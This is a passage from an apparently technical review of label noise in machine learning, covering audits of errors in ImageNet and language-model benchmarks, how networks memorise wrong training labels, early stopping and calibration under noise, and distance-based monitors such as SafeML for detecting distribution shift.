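Both crossover points depend on the assumption that a noisier dataset would contain more errors of the kind that confident learning found and workers could correct. A dataset with more random labeling mistakes, or with more of the errors that classifiers share, could have a different crossover point or none.

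Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the patterns in the label errors. Size can't be the whole explanation, because in their tests two released versions of ResNet-50, each from a different software library, ranked second and 28th under the corrected labels. The choice of images may also have favoured some models, because each corrected label was the one predicted by the ResNet-50 that flagged the images.

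### Four error rates for the same images

ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as its test set, have been through several audits, and the estimates differ widely.

A year before the ten-dataset audit, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues at Google Brain and DeepMind collected new ImageNet labels (*Are we done with ImageNet?*, 2020). They used six models to propose labels for each image. If every model agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without further checks, which left 24,889 images for people to judge. Five crowd workers said whether each proposed label was present, and a statistical method combined their answers, giving less weight to workers who seemed to make more mistakes. For animals, which are hard for non-experts to identify, the original label counted as a sixth vote. In the end, 46,837 images had at least one accepted label, and the researchers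 discarded the other 3,163.

The original labels match an accepted label on 90.02% of the remaining images. By this measure, two models were slightly more accurate, at 90.55% and 90.54%, than the original labels that had been used to score them. Recent progress also looks smaller when measured with the new labels. One extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

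Part of the missing progress came from models predicting which of several correct labels ImageNet used. A picture of a desktop computer usually shows a monitor and a keyboard, which are also ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the accepted labels at random would match the original label on 29.9% of the "desktop computer" images, but one leading model matched it on 71.1%.

The most recent audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, covers all 50,000 images. Seven annotators, trained by the researchers but not expert in most of the subjects, marked every object that stood out at first glance. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. These include the labels on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. The rest, about 8% of all images, show something from at least one ImageNet class, but not from the labeled one.

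| Audit | Images that people checked | Original label rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 on which at least one model disagreed with the label | 10.0% of the images with an accepted label |
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers | 5,440 flagged by confident learning | 5.8% of all images |
| Northcutt and colleagues, experts | 1,934 sampled from flagged and unflagged images | about 20% of all images |
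| *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* | all 50,000 | about 12% of all images |

The estimates differ partly because people checked different images and partly because they counted different things as errors. An image whose original label was correct but to which a second label also applied counts towards the 20% but not the 12%. The share of images with more than one correct label varies even more, from 14.9% in Beyer and colleagues' data to 33.3% in the new audit, partly because the new audit's annotators at first tried to mark every visible object, however small.

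The 14.9% is a share of the whole test set. Beyer and colleagues themselves give a figure of about 29%, because they count only the images they sent to people, which were about half of the test set. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) instead drew ten images at random from each class, 10,000 in all. Every class has the same number of validation images, so a rate from such a sample applies directly to the whole test set.

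Labels can remain uncertain even after annotators carefully check every image. In a case study on difficult images, the annotators behind the newest audit reconsidered labels that differed from the answers of GPT-4o, a language model that can process images. In about half the cases, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. They are now reviewing the images again with suggestions from newer models. The researchers expect only minor changes, but the suggestions may bias annotators towards the models' mistakes, and outside groups have had little time to check the results.

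The new labels raised measured accuracy far more for some models than for others. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02, the most accurate of the models trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained 0.05. This fits the pattern of models learning the label errors in their training set, although accepting multiple labels per image also raises scores.

### Audits of language-model tests

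In a test for language models, the observed label is the answer in the answer key. Either the key or the question can be wrong, and auditors usually count both as errors.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with questions that students collected from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random questions from each subject and had 14 experts check all 5,700. The experts judged whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the answer key gave that option. Where they could, they also traced the question to its original source. They found errors in more than 9% of the sampled questions. The sample gave every subject the same weight, although some subjects have far more questions than others in the full test. After adjusting for this, Gema and colleagues estimate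 that 6.49% of the questions in the full test have an error.

The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. In Virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and the answer key was wrong for about a third of the sample, often on quite simple questions. The researchers suspect that many of these mistakes arose when software extracted the questions from a textbook. Other subjects had different problems. The Professional Law questions, for example, are based on American law but don't specify the jurisdiction.

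Gema and colleagues checked the audit by comparing the judgments of three annotators in five of the worst subjects. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 1.0 in Formal Logic, 0.67 in Virology and 0.64 in Human Sexuality. The 57% figure for Virology therefore depends partly on who did the checking.

The paper also reports large changes in model rankings, but these are weak evidence. When the researchers removed the faulty Virology questions, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to a tie for first. Only 43 questions were left, and the models tied for first answered 40 of them correctly, one more than the models in fifth place. In Human Sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could cause such a fall only if at least 84% of the questions were faulty, far more than in any subject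 the experts checked. The fall more likely came from a difference in how the two evaluations ran the model or read its answers.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined fifteen older tests on which models had reached high scores, using random subsets of many of them. They had several leading models answer the questions and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong according to the key. To produce the cleaned tests, which they call "platinum" benchmarks, they corrected wrong keys and dropped questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise defective. One contradictory arithmetic problem gives a farmer ten stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the second.

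The resulting rates are shares of all the sampled questions, including those nobody inspected. The 51% in the audit of ten datasets was not calculated this way. The paper's text gives 5% for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, but its counts imply about 9%, or 27 of 300 questions. The researchers dropped 352 of 600 questions from VQA v2.0, a test that asks questions about photographs. In most of the fifteen tests, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

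On most of the cleaned tests, every model available in January 2025 still made at least one genuine error, even though the questions were easy. Developers had often assumed that the last few percent of errors on such tests were label noise and moved on to harder tests, which hid these failures.

Inspecting only the questions that models miss also biases the cleaned test. Auditors remove the penalty when a model contradicts a wrong key, but they never see the questions where every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The models keep credit for those answers, so the corrected scores are likely to be somewhat too high. The same applies to the images that Beyer and colleagues accepted because every model agreed with the label.

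### Harder tests in science, code and mathematics

Recent tests use questions that few people can answer, so few can check the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam contains about 2,500 such questions, written by specialists. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, reported in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse used its own literature-search software and had human experts check a sample. The exam's makers later reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Neither figure applies to the exam as a whole, which also covers mathematics and many other subjects.

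In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix faults in real software, and automatic checks test the results. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had checks that rejected correct solutions. If that finding is right, at least 16.4% of the full test (about 82 problems) has this flaw. The rate for the full test is probably well below 59.4%, because checks that reject correct solutions make models fail, so the audited problems were more likely to have them. The selection would also tend to miss checks that are too lenient, since those let models pass.

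OpenAI has also estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, are flawed. That estimate covers the whole set, so it is comparable with the 16.4%, not the 59.4%. OpenAI's models compete on both tests, and the company benefits if readers blame failures on the test, so an independent audit would be more convincing.

The research organisation Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and released a corrected version in June 2026. It said it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. This is lower than the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, but it is a share of all the problems in the collection, so a much larger share of FrontierMath is known to have had errors.

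## What wrong training labels do to a model

Annotators and programs make the same kinds of mistakes in training sets as in test sets, but training mistakes change the model. A neural network trained on partly wrong labels usually learns the general pattern first and memorises the individual errors later, so its accuracy depends heavily on when training stops.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that networks can memorise random labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained standard image classifiers without changing any settings. A small Inception network matched 100% of the random training labels but scored 9.78% on the test set, chance level for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75%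 on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of about a million random labels.

Theorists had attributed good test scores to limits on what a model can fit. The result challenged that explanation, because a network that can fit anything has no such limits. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still interprets the experiment as showing that deep networks do well on natural data even though they are not a simple class of models.

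Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks again fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. These results are for fully trained networks, so they don't show whether a network learns correct and wrong labels at the same time.

Labels that are always wrong affect a model differently from random labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was 10.1% when they drew each label at random from all ten digits, but 0.5% when they drew it from only the nine wrong ones. In the second case, no image was ever labeled with its true digit, so the network learned to avoid predicting that digit.

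### The pattern comes first

Baygorrea and Gomes also trained the network with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong, spreading the errors evenly over the other digits, and tested it against correct labels.

| Wrong training labels | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

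When any training labels were wrong, accuracy peaked between the third and sixth epochs. At epoch 5, with 40% of labels wrong, the network gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images and the wrong label for at most 3%. It began memorising the wrong labels around epoch 10 to 12 and reproduced 96% to 98% of them by epoch 200. The network could still reach 86% accuracy at 80% noise because the errors were divided among nine alternatives, so the true digit was still the most common label for each kind of image.

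Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, observed the same two phases on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped. They explain the order by each item's influence on the training updates, which is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. In an example with two classes and 10% of labels wrong, the network starts by giving each class about 50%. Every item then has an influence of about 0.5, so the correct labels together outweigh the wrong ones nine to one. Later, when the network gives the true class 95%, a correct label has an influence of 0.05 and a wrong one has 0.95. The wrong labels then have about twice the total influence of the correct ones, even though they are only a tenth of the data.

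The network must also be able to fit each error without disturbing its predictions for other items, which it can do when inputs have very many features. Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur even in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, if the number of features is slightly below the number of training items. As a remedy, they add a term to the training objective that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones.

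The accuracies after 200 epochs are close to the shares of correct training labels, which were 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Chen and colleagues predict this for a network that has seen enough data to cover the range of inputs but still fits every label. Such a network reproduces the transition matrix on new items, so its true accuracy is about 1 − ε. They also say that the noise averages out with far more data. If the training set contains many near-copies of each input with conflicting labels, no classifier can fit them all, and the best fit is the majority label, which is usually the true one.

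The reassuring early phase depends on the errors having no pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes also relabelled 40% of each digit as the next digit up. After one epoch, the network already gave 21% of the mislabelled images their wrong label, compared with 0.8% for the same amount of uniform noise. Little of this was memorisation, because the network would have matched about 19% even if its predictions were unrelated to which images were mislabelled. It was learning the relabelling pattern as if it were part of the task. Early stopping is likely to protect less against systematic errors, such as letters filed as memos, than against scattered ones.

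A network can also fit wrong labels before correct ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with some of the training answers replaced by wrong ones. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly earlier than the right ones. Liu and Lu attribute this to updating the network on the whole training set at once, whereas most developers update on small batches. They report the same order for MNIST digits when each update uses the whole training set.

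Liu and Lu's experiments also show that a network that memorises wrong labels can still retain the underlying rule in its weights. They took a network trained with 80% label noise and kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each hidden unit's weights, after which it was almost perfect on new sums. This filter relies on the known mathematics of modular addition, so it can't be used as it is on an image classifier. A more general method, which separated the hidden units that encoded the rule from those that encoded the noise, worked less well.

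### Stopping early with noisy labels

Developers usually decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on a validation set, which is data held out from training. Its labels normally come from the same source as the training labels and contain the same kinds of errors.

Scattered errors do little harm here. The network has never seen the validation items, so it cannot have memorised their wrong labels, and memorising the training errors lowers its score. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules by the test accuracy each lost relative to the best epoch, in percentage points:

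| Stopping rule | 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Validate on 5,000 noisy labels | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Validate on 500 noisy labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Waiting for the training loss to level off is nearly as bad as never stopping, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorises. Using a noisy validation set to decide when to stop avoids almost all of the damage. The size of the set matters mainly at 80% noise, because noise shrinks the measured accuracy gaps between epochs, as it does between models. With ten classes, a gap shrinks to a third of its true size at 60% noise and to a ninth at 80%. Two epochs that differ by nine points in true accuracy would then differ by one point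 on the noisy labels, which is well within chance variation for 500 items.

Chen and colleagues give a guarantee for a noisy validation set. With 1,000 items, the probability that a model's score exceeds its expected score on noisy labels by more than 4.8 points is at most 1%. That holds for one model chosen in advance. A developer who picks the best of 200 epochs needs the guarantee to hold for all 200 at once, which raises the margin from 4.8 to 7.0 points. In practice, epochs can be compared more precisely than this, because they are all scored on the same items with the same wrong labels.

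Their theory also bounds the true error rate of a high-scoring model under class-dependent noise. The error rate is at most the model's shortfall from the ceiling divided by the smallest gap between a diagonal entry of *T* and another entry in its row. With two classes and 20% uniform noise, the gap is 0.6, so a model that scores three percentage points below the ceiling is wrong on at most 5% of items.

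Some results are less favourable to validation. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) set aside 6,000 training images for validation and stopped training after five epochs without improvement. The resulting models were about two to seven percentage points less accurate than those from a stopping rule that needed no validation set. The proposed explanation is that a small validation set gives an unreliable estimate, and label noise makes it worse.

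Label Wave also needs no validation set. It counts how many training items change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training when that count first reaches a minimum, before memorisation changes predictions again. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025), which presents the method, reports that it produces better models than validation does at noise rates from 20% to 60%. The difference was negligible in the MNIST comparison, and with another setting Label Wave lost 3.0 points at 80% noise.

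Noisy validation fails when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one, as with the mostly mislabelled spam earlier. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* gives an example in which annotators label wolves "dog" more often than "wolf", so the validation score favours the epoch at which the model most reliably calls wolves dogs. The paper's theory supports noisy validation only for uniform noise, but the method also worked in its experiments with several other kinds. Those experiments used standard datasets and typical noise models, so they are weak evidence about cases where annotators habitually mistake one whole class for another.

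### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers give a probability for each class, and the highest one serves as the model's confidence. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies of the labels. If the labels are noisy, the best-fitting probabilities are therefore those of the observed labels. Uniform noise changes them as it changes measured accuracy: a true probability *p* becomes $p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\,\varepsilon/(K-1)$. A well-fitted model therefore has the same confidence, 1 − ε, in every unmistakable picture (*p* = 1). Class-dependent noise lowers confidence only for the classes that get mislabelled. In the email example, a well-fitted filter is 98% confident about an obvious ordinary message but only 80% confident about obvious spam. If annotators make mistakes mainly on blurred pictures,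 confidence falls mainly on those pictures.

The MNIST network roughly followed this prediction before it began to memorise. With 20% wrong labels, its average confidence on the training images was 74% around epoch 4, compared with the predicted 80%. With 40% wrong labels, it was 61% around epoch 6, compared with the predicted 60%. With correct labels, it was already 96% after the first epoch.

Memorisation then raises confidence again. By epoch 200, the network's predictions on the training images were nearly certain at every noise rate, including for images with wrong labels.

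A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the items to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Label noise can make a model underconfident or overconfident. A model whose training stops early tends to be underconfident. With 20% wrong labels, the MNIST network averaged about 74% confidence when it was already giving the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. A model that has memorised the noise tends to be overconfident. After 200 epochs, the same network was right on only 85.5% of new images. If it was as confident about them as about its training images, its confidence was about 14 points too high.

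A network can memorise label noise without becoming overconfident. In Liu and Lu's arithmetic tasks, networks too small to memorise the noise gave low probabilities even to correct answers. Among networks large enough to memorise all of it, the larger ones had higher test accuracy and lower cross-entropy on new sums.

Developers often correct a model's confidence with held-out data. If the held-out labels are noisy, the correction calibrates the model to the observed labels rather than the true ones. With 20% uniform noise and ten classes, a model with a true accuracy of 97.3% agrees with about 78% of the held-out labels. A correction based on those labels would set its average confidence to 78%, leaving it about 19 points underconfident. If the noise is uniform and its rate is known, the developer can solve the formula above for *p* instead. For other kinds of noise, solving for *p* requires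 the transition matrix or the error rate for each item. These conclusions follow from the loss function and the noise model, not from measurements of calibration under real annotators' errors, which are rarely uniform.

### Preference labels

The same reasoning applies to the preference data used to train reward models. A reward model scores each answer, and the difference *d* between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer, usually as $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 95% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 3. If annotators click the wrong button on 10% of comparisons, the observed preference is 86% and the fitted difference falls to about 1.8. At an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the fitted difference for this pair cannot exceed $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ however strong the true preference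 is, which gives a limit of about 2.2 at 10% noise.

Random slips of this kind shrink the difference between two answers but don't change which one ranks higher, as long as fewer than half of the clicks are wrong. But a systematic habit can change the ranking. If tired annotators tend to choose the longer answer, the reward model learns to favour length, and more data from the same annotators strengthens that preference.

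In the preference datasets described earlier, most disagreement between annotators was not pure annotation error. When people are divided over which of two responses is better, a reward model should give both responses similar scores. If a developer treated all disagreement as error and corrected for it, the model's scores would overstate how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

### When accuracy on familiar data misleads

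Developers often compare models on data like the training set and expect the best one to remain the best after a distribution shift. Across many datasets and kinds of model, accuracy on shifted data does rise with accuracy on familiar data, often along a straight line. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line", and a developer who knows the line can use it to forecast accuracy after a shift. However, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that memorised label noise can make the relation negative.

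Their first experiment used Colored MNIST, where the task is to say whether a digit is below five and the digit's colour is partly correlated with the label. They flipped some of the labels and trained networks of different widths until each fitted every training label. The shifted test data had correct labels and a much weaker link between colour and label. With little label noise, networks that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, but with more noise, networks that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data.

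The second experiment used satellite images from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a dataset in which the classifier must name the type of site in the picture. Sanyal and colleagues chose five types and selected the training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of region and type. They also corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The shifted test set came from a later period. They fine-tuned about 400 image networks that had already learned from ImageNet:

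| Training labels | Fit to the training set | Familiar and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Complete | Rise together |
| Noisy | Complete | Move in opposite directions |
| Noisy | Incomplete | Rise together, but less closely |

The models with an incomplete fit had stopped training early, had fewer units or had stronger weight penalties. Noisy training labels therefore reversed the relation only when the models memorised the noise. Without the misleading link between region and type, models trained on noisy labels showed almost no relation between the two accuracies.

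The theory behind these results is for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Only a few of the features are relevant to the class. A mislabelled item looks normal on the relevant features, so the classifier can fit its wrong label only by putting weight on irrelevant ones. This does little harm on data like the training data, where the irrelevant features vary at random and their contributions largely cancel out, but it does a lot of harm if a shift moves many of them at once in directions that push the total towards the wrong class.

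Sanyal and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error rate. Suppose the classifier uses *k* irrelevant features. The bound needs three conditions:

- Each of the *k* weights has a size between τ and *M*, with τ above zero.
- The shift pushes against the weights on average, by at least γ per unit of weight.
- The totals are small enough for the shift to overturn them: none of the positive ones exceeds *k*τγ.

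If *C* is the largest positive total and σ measures the random variation in the shift, the probability that the shift overturns a positive classification is at least

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

The number of irrelevant features matters. If the classifier uses 100 of them with a weight of 0.1 each, and the shift moves each by 0.25 in the wrong direction, the total changes by 2.5. With ten such features, it changes by only 0.25.

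More training data can make label noise more harmful. At a fixed noise rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and the classifier needs more irrelevant features to fit them. In a simulation with one signal feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets with noisy labels raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, while larger sets without label noise raised both.

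The second condition is the hardest to meet. In the simulation, the researchers built a separate shift for each trained classifier, pushing every irrelevant feature against that classifier's weight. They argue that real shifts need only be slightly unfavourable. But when they turned the shift away from the worst direction, the reversal weakened, and the usual positive relation returned as the angle approached 90 degrees. A shift in a random direction among 299 features would typically be within a few degrees of 90. The theory therefore describes shifts that oppose what the model has memorised rather than shifts in general.

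The image experiments don't depend on such a tailored shift, but both datasets contain a deliberate shortcut, and the satellite labels are noisier than those in the web-scraped Clothing1M. Part of the effect may come from the shortcut rather than from memorisation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) studied text classifiers with a misleading cue in the training data. As label noise rose, the genuine features predicted the labels less well while the cue remained as useful as before, so ordinary training relied on it more. Accuracy collapsed on test data in which the cue's relation to the label was reversed. A training method that keeps only features with a stable relation to the label across groups of data was largely unaffected.

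Wrong training labels can make a model's accuracy on familiar data a poor predictor of its accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, Lu and Wang (2025) flipped 25% of the training labels in PACS, a collection of images in styles such as photographs and sketches. As the network fitted more of the wrong labels during training, its accuracy on familiar styles stayed level but its accuracy on an unfamiliar style gradually fell, so a developer who tracked only the familiar styles would have seen no reason to stop training.

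Using accuracy on familiar data to forecast accuracy after a shift is therefore safest for models that have not memorised their label errors. Developers can partly check for this memorisation. If a fraction ε of the training labels is wrong, a model that matches more than 1 − ε of them must be repeating some of the errors. In the first set of CIFAR-10N labels, 17.23% are wrong, so a network that matches 90% of them is repeating at least 42% of the errors. A lower match doesn't rule out memorisation, because the model may repeat some wrong labels while missing some correct ones. If a model fails the check, the developer needs correctly labelled data from after the shift, because high accuracy on familiar data may no longer predict high accuracy there.

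## How distance-based monitors detect distribution shift

Developers usually lack correct labels for new data. A hospital, for example, may need a physician's review or weeks of follow-up to learn whether a diagnosis was right. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) treats this scarcity as the main obstacle to checking models in use. Most monitors work with the inputs and the classifier's predictions, which are available immediately.

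Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, the same share as in its training data, then in January it flags 5%. The classifier hasn't changed, so the inputs must have. But the increase alone doesn't show whether the cause is an outbreak or a new X-ray machine, or whether the classifier is still accurate.

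### The SafeML procedure

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) proposed SafeML, a monitor that compares new inputs with the training data one feature at a time. A feature is a number that describes an input, such as the brightness of a picture. SafeML summarises each feature by its empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), which gives the share of a sample at or below each value. If 30 of 100 pictures have a brightness of 40 or less, the ECDF at 40 is 0.3.

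| Step | Uses labels? |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier | Yes |
| Sort the training items by class and store the ECDF of each feature for each class | Yes |
| Choose an alarm threshold | Yes, if it depends on which test items the classifier got wrong |
| Collect new inputs in a buffer | No |
| Group them by predicted class | Only through the classifier, which learned from labels |
| Compute the distance between each group's ECDFs and the stored ones | Only through the stored ECDFs |
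| Compare the distance with the threshold | Only through the threshold |

If the distance is below the threshold, the system relies on the classifier. If it is slightly above, the monitor can collect more inputs before deciding, and if it is far above, a person or a backup system takes over. A self-driving car, for example, might ask the driver to take the wheel.

*Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) states that the first two steps assume trusted training data with no uncertainty about the labels.

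### Four ways to measure the distance

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two ECDFs:

$$D=\sup_x\,\lvert F_{\text{ref}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)\rvert$$

Suppose the stored brightness values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the new ones are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Half of the stored values and none of the new ones are at or below 20, so the gap at 20 is 0.5. No other point has a larger gap, so *D* = 0.5.

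The Cramér-von Mises distance adds up the squared gaps over the whole range, so it reflects many small differences as well as a single large one. The Anderson-Darling distance does the same but gives more weight to gaps in the tails, where values are unusually low or high. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the values have moved. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes it as the minimum cost of transforming one distribution into the other. For a single feature, it equals the area between the two ECDFs, which is 15 in the brightness example because every value rose by 15.

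The choice of distance affects what a monitor can detect. If 1% of inputs take on extremely high values, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance rises by at most 0.01, while the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as those values increase. But the Wasserstein distance is in the units of the feature, so developers must rescale features before comparing or averaging their distances.

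Even two samples from the same source differ by chance. When there is no shift, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between a buffer of *n* independent items and a much larger reference set exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ in 5% of cases. For 120 items, this threshold is about 0.124.

### From distance to estimated accuracy

Aslansefat and colleagues use the distance to estimate accuracy as well as to raise alarms. Their argument starts with two equally common classes and a classifier that assigns every value up to a cut-off *T* to class 1, whose values tend to be lower. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the distribution functions of the two classes, the error rate is

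$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[1-(F_1(T)-F_2(T))\bigr]$$

A wide gap between the classes therefore means few errors. (The paper's version of the formula omits the factor of one half.) The researchers then measure the distance between the old and new data for one class and use it as the estimated error rate, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.2 gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. They assume that a wide gap between old and new data means many errors, which doesn't follow from the formula. They support this assumption with intuition and experiments rather than a proof.

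The estimate can fail even in simple cases. Suppose class 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 100, class 2 is spread evenly from 100 to 200, and the classifier's cut-off is 100. If every class 2 value rises by 50, the distance for that class is 0.5, but the classifier still makes no mistakes. If the inputs stay the same and experts move the true boundary from 100 to 120, the distance is zero, but the classifier is now wrong on 10% of inputs. A monitor that uses only inputs cannot detect this second change, which is a pure concept shift.

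The researchers tested the estimates on artificial datasets. In one of them, XOR, the class depends on how two features combine, so no straight line separates the classes.

| Classifier | Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate | Average true accuracy | Lowest true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 77.2% | 59.1% | 50.8% |
| Decision tree | 92.8% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.1% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
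| Support vector machine | 93.1% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Random forest | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The estimate correctly ranked the linear classifier last, but it was 18 points too high on average and 26 points above the worst result, which Aslansefat and colleagues consider more important for safety. The Anderson-Darling estimate for the same classifier, 90%, was even less accurate.

Comparing features separately probably explains much of the error. Suppose the XOR points fill a square evenly and a classifier splits it down the middle with a vertical line. Each predicted class then covers half the range of one feature, which gives a distance of 0.5, and the full range of the other, which gives a distance of 0. The average is 0.25, so the estimated accuracy is 75%, although the classifier's actual accuracy is 50%.

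None of these artificial datasets included a deliberate shift. The results therefore cover weak and strong classifiers on familiar data, but don't show how well the estimate works after a shift, when a developer would need it.

### Choosing the buffer size and the threshold

The original SafeML paper left the buffer size and the threshold to the user. Farhad and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing each, using the CARLA driving simulator and classifiers that labeled driving as safe, moderate or dangerous.

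They chose the buffer size using power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The most demanding driving style needed 91 frames. They multiplied this by a safety factor of 1.3 and settled on 120, which is four seconds of simulation at 30 frames per second. But consecutive frames look much alike, so 120 of them carry less information than 120 independent items.

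For the threshold, they ran the classifier on labelled test items, picked out the ones it got wrong and measured how far these lay from a sample of the training data. That distance became the initial threshold. This step relies on the test labels, since a correct prediction with a wrong label would count as a mistake. The average distances for their nearest-neighbour classifier were:

| Distance | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions | Initial threshold |
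|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| Anderson-Darling | 8.6 | 35.4 | 9.6 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 1,570 | 5,743 | 388 |
| Wasserstein | 0.000032 | 0.000143 | 0.000138 |

Incorrect predictions lay roughly four times as far from the training data as correct ones. There were fewer incorrect predictions, and smaller samples can produce larger distances by chance, so the researchers repeated the comparison with random samples of various sizes and found that the incorrect predictions were still farther away. The first two columns of figures come from the entire test set and the thresholds from a separate run. The Anderson-Darling and Cramér-von Mises values depend heavily on sample size, which probably explains why their thresholds are so much lower than the distances for incorrect predictions. A threshold for these measures is valid only for the buffer size at which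 the developer set it.

Farhad and colleagues then raised the thresholds in small steps and counted alarms. An alarm was correct if the classifier got every item in the batch wrong and false if it got at least 80% right. They ignored batches in between, which are the hardest to judge. They found a suitable setting for every distance except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. One likely reason is that chance alone produces an average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of about 0.08 between 120 independent items and a large reference set, almost as high as the initial threshold of 0.087. With dangerous drivers, all the distances were much worse at separating good batches from bad ones.

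The researchers list uncertain dataset labels as a topic for future work and cite confident learning, the method used in the audit of ten test sets.

A developer can also set a threshold without knowing which predictions were wrong. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeML with the Wasserstein distance to check pictures of traffic signs. The data are resampled many times, and the p-value is the share of resampled distances that are at least as large as the observed one. By the paper's formula, the monitor flags a picture if the p-value for any of the three colour channels is 0.01 or less, which should cause false alarms on at most about 3% of familiar pictures if the p-values are accurate. The result is one input to a larger probability model of safety, along with measurements such as the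 vehicle's speed and the gap to the next vehicle. Calculating the p-value requires no labels for new or held-out pictures, but it measures only how unusual a picture is, not how likely the classifier is to get it wrong.

### Fitting the error rate to the distance

Instead of assuming that the distance equals the error rate, a developer can measure how the two are related. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, did this for traffic signs. They took labelled pictures, corrupted some with artificial fog and frost, and built batches in which the share of correct predictions ranged from none to all. For each batch they computed the distance *D* from the training data and fitted a curve to the error rates:

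$$\text{estimated error rate}=a+bD+cD^2$$

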